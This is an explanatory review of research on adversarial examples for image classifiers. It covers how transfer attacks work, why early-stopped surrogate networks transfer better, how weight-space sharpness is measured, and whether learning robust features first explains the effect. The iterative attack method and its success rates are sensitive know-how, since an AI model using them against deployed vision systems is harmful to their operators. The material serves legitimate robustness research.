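# Early stopping, flat minima and the transfer of adversarial examples

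## What transfers, and what a flat loss landscape means

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. An attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and changes its pixels too faintly for most people to notice, and the network then mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that many of them also fooled other networks, including networks with a different number of layers or a different training set, a property researchers call transferability. They had expected each example to be an accident of a particular training run.

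Transfer was uneven from the start. On handwritten digits, adversarial examples made on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units misled a network with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time. Examples made on the smaller network misled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Random noise of larger average size never misled either network, so the changes carried over for some reason other than their size. The asymmetry is a first hint that some networks are better than others for making adversarial examples that transfer, and many later studies try to find out which ones and why.

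### Surrogate, target and attack

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on one network, the surrogate model, and then tries it on a separate network, the target model (some papers write "victim model"). The attacker finishes the example without reading the target's weights or gradients or sending it any inputs. In a white-box attack, the surrogate and the target are the same network, and the attacker can read its weights and gradients. Other attacks send many inputs to the target and learn from its outputs.

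Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) describe the usual setup in *Going Further*, one of the main studies of early stopping and flatness. The attacker doesn't know the target's weights or architecture and never queries it, but can train a surrogate on the same training data, which is a generous assumption. The attack succeeds if the target assigns any wrong label. A researcher who picks the best surrogate by trying candidates on the targets has in effect queried them, so Gubri and colleagues made such choices with a separate set of images and target models.

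The standard way to compute the adversarial example is the basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, built by repeating an older single-step attack. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Write x for the image, y for its correct label and w for the network's weights. Starting from x₀ = x, the attacker repeats

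xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(w; xₜ, y)) ).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same small step α. Clip then keeps each pixel within ε, the perturbation budget, of its original value and within the valid range of pixel values. Later papers often call this procedure I-FGSM.

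Gubri and colleagues used ε = 4/255 and 50 steps of ε/10. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a pixel that starts at 100 moves by 0.4 per step and can end anywhere between 96 and 104. Ten steps in one direction take it to the limit, so the attack has 40 more steps to adjust the perturbation within those limits.

The success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies:

success rate = 100 × (adversarial examples misclassified by the target) ÷ (all adversarial examples tried).

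Gubri and colleagues started from 1,000 test images that every target classified correctly, because images that a target misclassifies even without an attack would inflate this rate. They averaged the rate over ten target architectures and, on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes), over three independently trained surrogates.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark in which the surrogate was a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. The attacks had a budget of 16/255 and were tested on an "ImageNet-compatible" set of 1,000 images, which suits networks trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection much larger than CIFAR-10. The basic iterative method fooled the surrogate 99.6% of the time, but it fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, only 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer,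 which has a quite different architecture, only 7.5%. The single-step attack did far worse on the surrogate, at 49.2%, but better on VGG-16 and the transformer, at 54.6% and 11.9% respectively. Optimizing an attack further against the surrogate can therefore reduce transfer. The usual explanation is that the iterative attack overfits by exploiting peculiarities of the surrogate that the target lacks.

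Success rates from different studies can't be compared directly. Wang and colleagues allowed four times the budget that Gubri and colleagues did and attacked different targets, and either difference alone can change the success rate a lot. Comparisons are meaningful when only the surrogate changes.

### Training and early stopping

Training is the search for weights that make the loss low on the training data. Nearly all the surrogates in this literature come from stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. At each step the algorithm draws a small random batch of training images, computes the average gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a little way against it:

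w ← w − η · (average of ∇_w L over the batch).

The step size η is the learning rate. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues put typical batch sizes at 32 to 512 images in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). Because each batch is a sample, the gradient is noisy and the weights jitter as they descend. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with the batches of 128 that Gubri and colleagues used, an epoch is about 390 steps.

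Large steps make quick progress at first but stop the weights from settling, so practitioners cut the learning rate on a schedule, which is called learning-rate decay. Here the cuts are usually sudden and tenfold. On CIFAR-10, Gubri and colleagues trained for 150 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 50, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the rest. On ImageNet, they trained for 90 epochs and cut the rate after epochs 30 and 60.

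Early stopping began as a remedy for overfitting. In some training runs, accuracy on test images peaks and then falls as the network learns idiosyncrasies of its training data, so practitioners stop training near the peak. An attacker can also use early stopping to choose a surrogate model. The attacker saves the weights after every epoch, measures how well adversarial examples from each saved copy fool a held-out group of models, and keeps the copy whose examples fool them best, regardless of its accuracy on ordinary images.

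The learning-rate schedule makes this result harder to interpret. The learning rate drops tenfold between epochs 45 and 55, so if a surrogate from epoch 55 transfers better than one from epoch 45, the cause may be the extra training or the smaller steps.

### Two landscapes

The loss L(w; x, y) depends on both the weights and the image, and "loss landscape" can mean either of two surfaces.

In weight space, each point on the loss surface is a whole network, and its height is that network's average loss over a fixed set of training images. SGD moves the weights to reduce this loss. In input space, each point is an image, and its height is the loss of one fixed network on that image, which the basic iterative method increases by changing the image. A "flat minimum" therefore normally means a set of weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift, while a "flat maximum" in the attack literature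 normally means an image whose loss stays high when its pixels shift. Such an image is called a flat adversarial example. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) distinguishes between measuring its flatness by the loss in the image's neighbourhood and by how much the gradient changes there.

A loss can be flat in weight space but sharp in input space, or the reverse. For a model with one weight w, one input x and loss ½(wx − y)², the curvature is x² with respect to w and w² with respect to x. At w = 10 and x = 0.1, these are 0.01 and 100, so the loss is very flat in weight space and very sharp in input space at the same point. The relation is much harder to work out in a network with millions of weights, and only measurement can settle whether a training method that flattens the loss in one space also flattens it in the other.

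The literature does confuse flatness in the parameters with flatness in the input. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes flat maxima as regions where small changes in the model's parameters barely alter the loss. Its leading example, however, is reverse adversarial perturbation, which shifts the image and leaves the parameters unchanged. The two are easy to confuse because the mathematics is so similar. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm designed for attacking images to find the nearby parameter values with the highest loss.

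### Measuring sharpness in weight space

Keskar and colleagues, following an informal definition from 1997 by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, describe a flat minimum as one around which the loss varies slowly over a relatively large neighbourhood. At a sharp minimum it climbs quickly within a small one. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, used a precise version, with L(w) now standing for the average training loss:

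sharpness = the maximum of L(w + e) − L(w) over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ.

Here e is a shift of all the weights, ‖e‖ is its length, and the neighbourhood size ρ is the maximum length allowed. The formula gives the largest rise in training loss within that distance. Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that aims to find weights for which the highest training loss within that distance is low.

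Suppose a model has a single weight w and loss L = ½aw², which is lowest at w = 0, and let ρ = 0.1. The worst shift moves w to 0.1 or −0.1, where the loss is ½ × a × 0.01. Sharpness is therefore 0.01 when a = 2 and 0.25 when a = 50. The loss at the minimum is zero in both cases, so training loss alone doesn't show which minimum is sharper.

The number a is the second derivative of the loss, its curvature. For a network with many weights, the second derivatives form a square table called the Hessian, and two summaries of it serve as the common measures of sharpness:

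- The largest Hessian eigenvalue is the curvature in the single direction where the loss bends upward most. Gubri and colleagues call it worst-case sharpness.
- The Hessian trace is the sum of the curvatures over all the weight directions. It tracks the average rise in loss when the weights move at random.

Both follow from approximating the loss near w by its slope and curvature. At a minimum the slope is zero, so shifting the weights by e raises the loss by about ½eᵀHe, where H is the Hessian. The largest such rise within distance ρ is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of H. If each weight instead moves by independent random noise with standard deviation ρ, the average rise is ½ρ² times the trace of H. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove both relations for small ρ, in a version that scales each weight's shift to the weight's size.

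Two bowls can have the same trace but different sharpness. Suppose one has curvatures 50 and 2 in its two directions, and another has 26 in each. Both have a trace of 52, but their largest eigenvalues are 50 and 26, so at ρ = 0.1 the sharpness is 0.25 for the first and 0.13 for the second.

Nobody writes out the full Hessian of a real network, because with ten million weights it would have 100 trillion entries. Gubri and colleagues instead used the software from *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), which multiplies the Hessian by vectors. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as one gradient. Repeated multiplication converges to the top eigenvalue, and averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v estimates the trace. Gubri and colleagues ran both calculations after every epoch, on a random sample of 1,000 training images.

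Each measure has limits. Yao and colleagues warn that the top eigenvalues may not represent the whole landscape of a network with millions of weights. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around their sharp minima rose steeply only within a small subspace, around 5% of the whole, and was relatively flat in most other directions. The trace adds up the curvature in all directions, but away from a minimum some curvatures can be negative and cancel positive ones. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) therefore treats the trace as a valid indicator where the Hessian is positive definite, so that the loss curves upward in every direction.

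The link between the largest eigenvalue and the maximum formula holds at a minimum, but an early-stopped network may not have reached one. If the weight in the shallow bowl with a = 2 is at 0.5, the curvature is still 2, but the worst shift moves the weight to 0.6 and raises the loss from 0.25 to 0.36. This rise of 0.11, compared with 0.01 at the bottom of the bowl, comes mostly from the slope. Gubri and colleagues define sharpness by the maximum formula but track it during training with the two Hessian measures, which leave out the slope.

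Sharpness also depends on how a network's weights are scaled. In networks with the common ReLU activation, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but can greatly change the Hessian. Both versions compute the same function of the image, so the basic iterative method yields the same adversarial examples on both, and these transfer equally well. Raw weight-space sharpness therefore cannot by itself determine transferability. It may still be informative among networks that share an architecture and a training recipe and have not been deliberately rescaled. Adaptive measures, which scale each weight's perturbation to the size of the weight, remove this ambiguity.

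The size of the neighbourhood also matters, and Hessian measures describe only an infinitesimally small one. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares them with versions that move the weights a finite distance, testing how well each, paired with a measure of the model's complexity, accounts for the gap between training and test loss. The larger distances often did substantially better, and the choice of distance typically mattered much more than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue. The experiments do not cover adversarial transfer, but they are a reason not to assume that flatness at one scale means flatness at another.

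### The two questions

Do adversarial examples transfer better from a surrogate when its training is stopped early, or when it is trained to be flat in weight space, and by how much? If both help, does early stopping help *because* it leaves the network in a flatter region of the loss landscape? Showing that both help would not be enough to establish this, since early stopping also changes much else about a network. The older explanation doesn't involve flatness. It holds that networks first learn robust features, which are patterns that stay predictive under small adversarial changes, and learn more brittle ones later.

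## How much early stopping improves transfer

The first reports that an undertrained network can make a better surrogate than a fully trained one date from 2020. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, first posted that July, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) proposed undertrained networks as surrogates for attacks that send the target no queries.

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, made adversarial examples on a ResNet-18 surrogate at different epochs of training and tested them on five other networks. Transfer improved sharply in the early epochs and then declined gradually. Researchers had by default used the surrogate from the last epoch, so an attacker could apparently do better by stopping training earlier. Benz and colleagues had expected this because they believed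 that networks learn robust features first.

Gubri and colleagues credit the finding to that paper and to two others from 2021, one by Chaoning Zhang and colleagues and one by Vikram Nitin. Benz, Zhang and Kweon worked on both the first paper and Zhang's, so the three papers are not three independent findings.

### The gain, target by target

Gubri and colleagues measured this most fully, in a paper posted in April 2023 and revised in February 2024. They trained ResNet-50 surrogates on both datasets, attacked them after every epoch, and tested the adversarial examples on ten fully trained targets per dataset. The CIFAR-10 targets were three ResNets, a wide ResNet, two DenseNets, two VGGs, Inception v3 and ConvMixer. Against each of these, the success rate peaked between epochs 51 and 55 of 150, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and was lower at the end of training.

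At a budget of 4/255, adversarial examples from the fully trained surrogate fooled the average CIFAR-10 target 56.06% of the time, and those from the early-stopped surrogate did so 70.16% of the time. On ImageNet, early stopping raised the rate only from 17.81% to 19.97%.

Elsewhere in the paper, Gubri and colleagues give a second pair of averages for CIFAR-10, 56.6% and 67.7%, for the same architecture and stopping epoch. They don't explain why the two pairs differ, so it is safer to put the gain at roughly 11 to 14 points. On ImageNet, a smaller ResNet-18 surrogate gained 1.2 points, from 13.3% to 14.5%.

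Results differ greatly between targets, which the averages don't show. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate in per cent, first from the fully trained ResNet-50 surrogate and then from the early-stopped one. The averages are plain means across targets. The CIFAR-10 average covers nine targets because the breakdown leaves out ConvMixer.

| Dataset and target | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
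|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-50 | 44.7 → 46.1 | 81.2 → 87.8 | 97.4 → 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10: Inception v3 | 22.6 → 27.1 | 49.4 → 66.8 | 79.3 → 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG19 | 9.2 → 13.0 | 26.3 → 44.3 | 60.5 → 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10: average of nine | 26.8 → 30.2 | 57.4 → 71.0 | 84.4 → 96.1 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-50 | 18.7 → 23.8 | 44.5 → 51.5 | 77.5 → 82.0 |
| ImageNet: VGG19 | 7.6 → 8.7 | 16.2 → 18.4 | 33.4 → 35.9 |
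| ImageNet: ViT-B (transformer) | 1.1 → 1.1 | 1.8 → 2.2 | 3.7 → 3.6 |
| ImageNet: Swin-S (transformer) | 1.4 → 1.5 | 3.3 → 2.7 | 6.7 → 5.9 |
| ImageNet: average of ten | 7.3 → 8.6 | 17.7 → 19.8 | 35.4 → 38.2 |

On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, early stopping improved transfer least for the ResNet-50 target, which has the same architecture as the surrogate. The gain was 6.6 points, compared with about 18 each for VGG13 and VGG19. This pattern would suit an attacker, because early stopping helps most where transfer is otherwise poor.

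The pattern is reversed on ImageNet, where the ResNet-50 target gained 7.0 points and none of the other nine targets gained more than 2.9. Without the ResNet-50, the average gain falls from about 2 points to 1.5, which is probably the more relevant figure for an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture.

Early stopping barely changes transfer to the two vision transformers. At 4/255, the number of successes out of 1,000 images goes from 18 to 22 against ViT-B and from 33 to 27 against Swin-S. Gubri and colleagues report three repeats for CIFAR-10 but none for ImageNet, so differences of a few images are best read as no change. The success rate against both transformers also levelled off at the end of training instead of falling.

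### Why the budget matters

No attack can succeed with a perturbation budget of zero, because every target model already classifies all the test images correctly. If the budget is very large, the attacker could replace the entire image, and almost any surrogate would work. The difference in success rate between two surrogates must therefore shrink at both extremes, and its measured size depends partly on the budget used in the experiment.

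On CIFAR-10, early stopping raises the transfer success rate by an average of 3.4 points at 2/255, 13.6 at 4/255 and 11.7 at 8/255. The average gain drops at the largest budget because the attack already fools some targets almost every time without early stopping. Against ResNet-50 at 8/255, early stopping adds only 2.2 points, but it cuts the share of adversarial examples that fail from 2.6% to 0.4%. Attacks on VGG19 have more room to improve, and there the gain grows with the budget, from 3.8 points to 18.0 to 27.0. The effect could therefore be hard to see in a study that used only easy targets and a large budget.

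The budget doesn't explain the weak result on ImageNet, though. Even at 8/255, attacks from the fully trained surrogate succeed only 35% of the time, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, but early stopping still adds less than 3 points.

Gubri and colleagues also trained the CIFAR-10 targets themselves, with the same recipe as the surrogate, but took pretrained ImageNet targets from the PyTorch library. The stopping point they chose for the ImageNet surrogate was proportionally much later, at epoch 66 of 90, compared with epoch 54 of 150 for CIFAR-10. They didn't vary these things one at a time, so it's unclear whether the dataset itself is responsible for the smaller effect on ImageNet. An estimate of the effect based on CIFAR-10 alone would be far too optimistic for ImageNet.

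### Choosing the epoch without querying the target

An attacker who wants to stop early has to decide when. Testing adversarial examples from each of the 150 saved copies on the real target and keeping the best copy would break the no-query assumption, because with 1,000 examples per copy the attacker would send the target 150,000 inputs. In a research paper, this method would also overstate the success rate. Success rates fluctuate from one epoch to the next, so the highest of 150 measurements on the same images is partly luck.

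Gubri and colleagues therefore chose the epoch on stand-in networks, making 1,000 adversarial examples from separate images after each epoch. For CIFAR-10 there were nine of these networks:

- another ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152
- DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169
- a wide ResNet
- VGG11 and VGG16
- GoogLeNet
- MLP-Mixer, which has no convolutions of the usual kind

For ImageNet there were eight, including two vision transformers. This procedure selected epochs 54 and 66, and the early-stopped rates in the table come from those two copies.

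On CIFAR-10, using one stopping epoch for every target loses almost no transfer, because transfer to all ten real targets peaks within the same five epochs. On ImageNet, no single epoch suits every target. Some non-transformer targets were easiest to fool at epoch 31 or 35 and others at epoch 62 or 67, again just after cuts in the learning rate. Epoch 66 is too late for the first group, so the ImageNet averages somewhat understate the gain for an attacker who knew each target's best epoch.

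The stand-ins are closely related to the real targets. VGG11 and VGG16 stand in for VGG13 and VGG19, and a DenseNet-121 stands in for a DenseNet-201. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an attacker can pick a useful epoch without using the target, but weaker evidence that the same epoch would suit a target from an unfamiliar architecture family.

Early stopping also saves less computation than it seems to. Gubri and colleagues calculate that the early-stopped surrogate needs 36% of the computation of full training on CIFAR-10 and 77% on ImageNet, but they count only training. Fifty attack steps on 1,000 images take 50,000 gradient computations, as many as one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set. An attacker who tests every epoch of a 150-epoch run this way uses about as much computation to find the best copy as to train the network. Early stopping therefore saves computation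 only if the attacker already knows roughly when to stop. On CIFAR-10 with this schedule, stopping a few epochs after the first cut in the learning rate would be good enough.

### Later evidence, including transformers

Li, He and colleagues (2025) partially replicate this result in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*. Their attack uses many copies of one network, saved at different points in its training, rather than a single early-stopped copy. At each step, it averages the copies' input gradients and uses the average to update the pixels.

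The attack ranks the copies by the gap between training accuracy and validation accuracy (accuracy on images kept out of training). This gap usually starts small and widens as the network overfits. Copies whose validation accuracy is below 60% of its final value are discarded, since a network that has learned very little makes a poor surrogate. Each remaining copy gets a weight that falls exponentially as its gap grows, and the attack adds copies in order of increasing gap until they account for 98% of the total weight.

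To test the ranking, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet for 100 epochs and attacked four convolutional networks and four vision transformers with a budget of 16/255. The average success rate rose as they added copies in order of rank, but fell when they added the last 40, which were the most overfitted. Their selection rule averaged 61.2% over the eight targets, compared with 54.3% for copies drawn uniformly at random. That fits the claim that late copies transfer worse.

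In this experiment, selecting copies did improve transfer to the four transformers, with a success rate of 33.3% compared with 27.8% for uniformly drawn copies. The surrogate was a convolutional network, as in Gubri and colleagues' study, but the budget was at least twice as large, and averaging many copies is a stronger attack than using one. A similar advantage might not have been visible at their success rates of 2% or 3%.

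On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues compared 40 copies from one ResNet-18 training run with 40 well-trained networks, ten from each of four architectures. Adversarial examples made with the copies fooled four target networks 99.9% of the time on average, compared with 98.2% for those made with the well-trained networks. Surprisingly, a single training run matched such a varied collection, but both rates are so close to 100% that we can't tell from this comparison how large the advantage is.

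Gubri and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the target's training data. Li and colleagues instead trained the surrogate on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and the targets on the other 45,000, and the success rate was still 98.4%. Attacks using intermediate copies of the surrogate can evidently transfer well without any shared training images, but the experiment doesn't test whether they still transfer better than attacks using the final copy.

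Li and colleagues also used a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, as the surrogate. They compared copies from its training run with copies from LGV, which trains a finished network further at a high learning rate and collects copies along the way. Adversarial examples made with the training-run copies fooled other transformers 45.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for LGV. Against convolutional targets the rates were much closer, at 40.7% and 38.0%. This suggests that examples made with earlier copies of a transformer transfer better to other transformers, but LGV's copies differ in more than their timing, since the high learning rate moves them to other parts of weight space.

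A direct test on transformers would compare a single surrogate stopped early with the same network at the end of training. Neither Gubri and colleagues, whose surrogates were all ResNets, nor Li and colleagues ran that comparison. The measured gain from stopping a single surrogate early therefore comes from convolutional networks.

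## The view that early stopping works because robust features are learned first

Benz and colleagues, Chaoning Zhang and colleagues, and Vikram Nitin all attribute the benefit of early stopping to networks learning robust features before brittle ones. An attack on the early network has to exploit robust features, which most other networks also use, whereas an attack on the finished network can more easily exploit brittle features, which fewer networks share.

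### Robust and non-robust features

The terms come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Their definitions cover a two-class problem in which the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the animal looks, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

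average of y · f(x) ≥ u, for some u > 0.

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst change δ that the attacker's budget allows:

average of [ lowest value of y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even with γ = 0, so an attacker can turn its average agreement with the label into disagreement.

Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker can move each pixel by up to ε. The worst attack lowers y · f(x) by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Take two features for which y · f(x) averages 0.8 on ordinary images, one with absolute weights summing to 20 and the other to 100. At ε = 4/255, the first drops to 0.49 and is robust, while the second drops to −0.77 and is not. The two are equally useful on ordinary images, so usefulness alone would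 not make ordinary training favor the first. Robustness also depends on ε, because a large enough attack works on robust features too. At ε = 16/255, the first feature drops to −0.45.

Ilyas and colleagues used non-robust features to explain why adversarial examples transfer at all. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that flips those features in one network will flip them in the other. The explanation of early stopping also requires the claim that perturbations of robust features transfer better than perturbations of non-robust ones.

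### Four altered training sets

Nobody can list a network's features and delete selected ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks as filters to make four altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set.

To build D_R, the robust set, they started with a network trained on adversarial examples whose perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. (This length is the square root of the summed squared changes over the whole image, whereas the budget ε limits the change to each pixel.) For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted it over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the network's second-to-last layer. They then gave the adjusted image x's label. Because the starting image was picked at random, patterns that this network ignores should carry no information about that label.

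D_NR, the non-robust set, comes from the same procedure with an ordinarily trained network as the filter. The procedure does not limit how far the starting image may move in either case.

The other two sets consist of adversarial examples with new labels. For each image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class, perturbed the image by a length of at most 0.5 to make an ordinary network predict that class, and labelled the image as that class. In D_rand the target class is random. In D_det it is always the next class in the list, so every label looks wrong to a person. For example, a photograph of a cat gets a faint perturbation towards "deer" and the label "deer".

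They then trained new networks on these sets in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with two ordinary CIFAR-10 runs for comparison. Only the first four rows have robustness figures.

| Training | No attack | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
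| D_R | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| D_NR | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| D_rand | 63.3 | | |
| D_det | 43.7 | | |

The last two rows are surprising. A network that had seen only cats labelled "deer", deer labelled "dog" and so on still classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. It can't have learned this from the visible animals, which would have taught it to call a cat a deer. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to critics, Ilyas and colleagues conclude that standard attacks change patterns that help to classify new images.

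They also connected this result to transfer by training five architectures on a version of D_det made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after ordinary training. We would expect this if transfer depends on shared brittle features.

### Evidence for the order of learning

Benz and colleagues measured input smoothness by adding faint random noise to an image and taking the cosine of the angle between the input gradients before and after. A value of 1 means that the gradient's direction stays the same. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the value fell during ordinary training and stayed close to 1 during adversarial training. It was above 0.9 for a network trained on D_R, very low for one trained on D_rand, and in between for one trained on D_NR. They inferred that a network moves from robust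 towards non-robust features during ordinary training.

That inference is weak, because a smooth function need not be robust. The brittle feature in the earlier example, with weights summing to 100, has the same gradient everywhere, so its cosine would be 1. Networks also tend to be close to linear early in training. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) attributes almost all of a network's initial gain in performance to learning a function correlated with a linear classifier. The cosine could therefore fall simply because the function becomes more complicated. In the D_rand run, the cosine rose during roughly the first 25 epochs, while accuracy was still at chance, so a high value doesn't require useful features.

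A second experiment is more convincing because the two kinds of feature lead to different predictions. Benz and colleagues perturbed images from D_R towards the previous class in the list, so that a deer image had robust patterns for "deer", brittle patterns for "cat", and the label "cat". After training on these images, a network that relies on robust patterns should classify an ordinary deer as a cat, while one that relies on brittle patterns should classify it as a deer. The share of predictions based on robust patterns rose quickly in the first few epochs, peaked around 80% and then fell sharply. The share based on brittle patterns rose slowly and eventually overtook it. The network had apparently learned the robust patterns first and then forgotten most of them.

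The result depended on batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales a network's internal activations using averages over each training batch. Without it, the network used robust patterns throughout training and did not use brittle ones. Gradient descent therefore does not always learn robust patterns first and brittle ones later, but most surrogates in this literature, including the usual ResNets, use batch normalisation.

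Benz and colleagues also used the removal of batch normalisation to test whether robust features transfer better. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 with the basic iterative method fooled five other ImageNet networks 69.1% of the time on average. The rate was 88.7% for examples from a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation and 97.2% for examples from an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training with much smaller perturbations also produces good surrogates. These comparisons support the claim, although each change to the training alters input smoothness as well as the mix of features.

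Other work suggests a similar order of learning. Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, reported a stage of training when networks start to rely heavily on non-robust features to raise their natural accuracy. Benz and colleagues add an argument based on image frequencies. Networks tend to learn coarse patterns before fine ones, and researchers generally associate non-robust features with fine detail.

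But the simple features a network learns first needn't be robust. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) describes work that attributes networks' lack of robustness to their preference for the simplest features. A network that tells swans from bears by the background alone, for example, has learned something easy but fragile. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a mathematical setting in which gradient descent favours a shortcut, a misleading correlation in the training data, over the real signal. Such a shortcut may or may not be robust to small pixel changes, so the theorem doesn't contradict Benz and colleagues. It does suggest that what a network learns first depends on the data and not on robustness alone.

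### The prediction and the test

If adversarial examples from a fully trained surrogate transfer worse because the surrogate has shifted from robust to non-robust features, then surrogates trained on only one kind of feature should show opposite trends. Transfer from a surrogate trained only on robust features should peak early and then decline, while transfer from one trained only on non-robust features should start low and improve as it learns them. Plotted against the training epoch, the two success rates should cross in an X.

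If this view is right, an ordinary surrogate that comes to rely more on brittle features should also become worse at fooling targets that use robust features and better at fooling targets that use brittle ones.

Gubri and colleagues tested both directions on CIFAR-10. They first trained ResNet-50 surrogates on D_R and D_NR and attacked the ten ordinary targets described earlier. As with the surrogate trained on the original images, transfer from both peaked around epochs 50 and 100, when they cut the learning rate, and then declined. This happened against every target, and the curves did not cross as predicted.

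Next they used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate to attack four ResNet-50 targets, one trained on each altered set. They adapted the perturbation budget to each target's vulnerability, using 16/255 for D_R, 2/255 for D_NR, and 1/255 for D_rand and D_det. The same epoch of surrogate training was best against all four targets, and adversarial examples from later epochs transferred worse even to the three targets trained on non-robust sets.

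Gubri and colleagues concluded that the early-stopped network resembles both robust and non-robust networks more closely than the fully trained one does, and that early stopping does not work by favouring robust features.

### How much the test settles

In the first direction, the D_R surrogate's decline is what the older view predicts, so the case against that view rests on the D_NR surrogate. But D_NR also contains some robust features. Benz and colleagues point out that the unlimited changes used to make it can carry over robust patterns, and its intermediate smoothness score fits such a mixture. A surrogate trained on a mixture might learn robust features first and brittle ones later, like an ordinary network, and its transfer would then peak and fall as the older view predicts. In defence of the test, a network trained on D_NR ends up with almost no robustness (0.82% accuracy under an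 attack of length 0.25), so robust features can't play much of a role by the end of training.

D_R also contains some brittle patterns. A network trained on it keeps 21.85% accuracy under attacks of length 0.5, while the adversarially trained network keeps 70.90%. These patterns are only one possible reason for the gap. Under attacks of length 0.25, Ilyas and colleagues measured 77.33% accuracy on D_R's training images, 62.49% on new images made the same way, and 48.20% to 48.27% on ordinary test images. Much of the gap therefore comes from imperfect generalisation and from the difference between altered and ordinary images.

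D_rand and D_det would have made cleaner surrogates, because their perturbations are small by construction. Gubri and colleagues excluded them because training was unstable. This instability is consistent with the long period of chance-level accuracy that Benz and colleagues saw on D_rand. Even D_NR needed half the usual initial learning rate.

The second direction uses D_rand and D_det as targets, and its results are much harder to explain on the older view. A small amount of robust information leaks into D_rand, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. But in D_det, robust patterns point to the wrong class, so a network trained on it can classify ordinary images correctly only by using brittle patterns. If an ordinary surrogate comes to rely more on those brittle patterns, its adversarial examples should fool the D_det target more often, but Gubri and colleagues found that they fool it less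 often.

The separation isn't perfect even in D_det. When Ilyas and colleagues scored the network they trained on it against the shifted labels, where a cat counts as "deer", it was right 16.2% of the time, so it had also learned some robust patterns. That is well below the 43.7% it scored on the correct labels, and probably too little to reverse the trend.

Each curve uses a single budget for all epochs, so the different budgets can't explain the peaks. Success rates near 0% or 100% would flatten a curve but wouldn't turn a rise into a fall. The heights of the four curves aren't comparable, and Gubri and colleagues don't compare them.

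The budgets do affect what the D_R result means. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so a perturbation with per-pixel budget ε can reach a Euclidean length of √3,072 × ε, or about 55ε. That is at most 0.22 at 1/255 and 0.43 at 2/255, but as much as 3.5 at 16/255. The network behind D_R had learned to resist perturbations of length 0.5, and attacks on the D_R target can be seven times longer. At that size, many of its "robust" features are probably no longer robust. Gubri and colleagues had little choice but to use a large budget, because an attack too weak to change these features would hardly ever succeed. But the D_R curve therefore shows only how well the surrogate's perturbations alter them under a strong attack.

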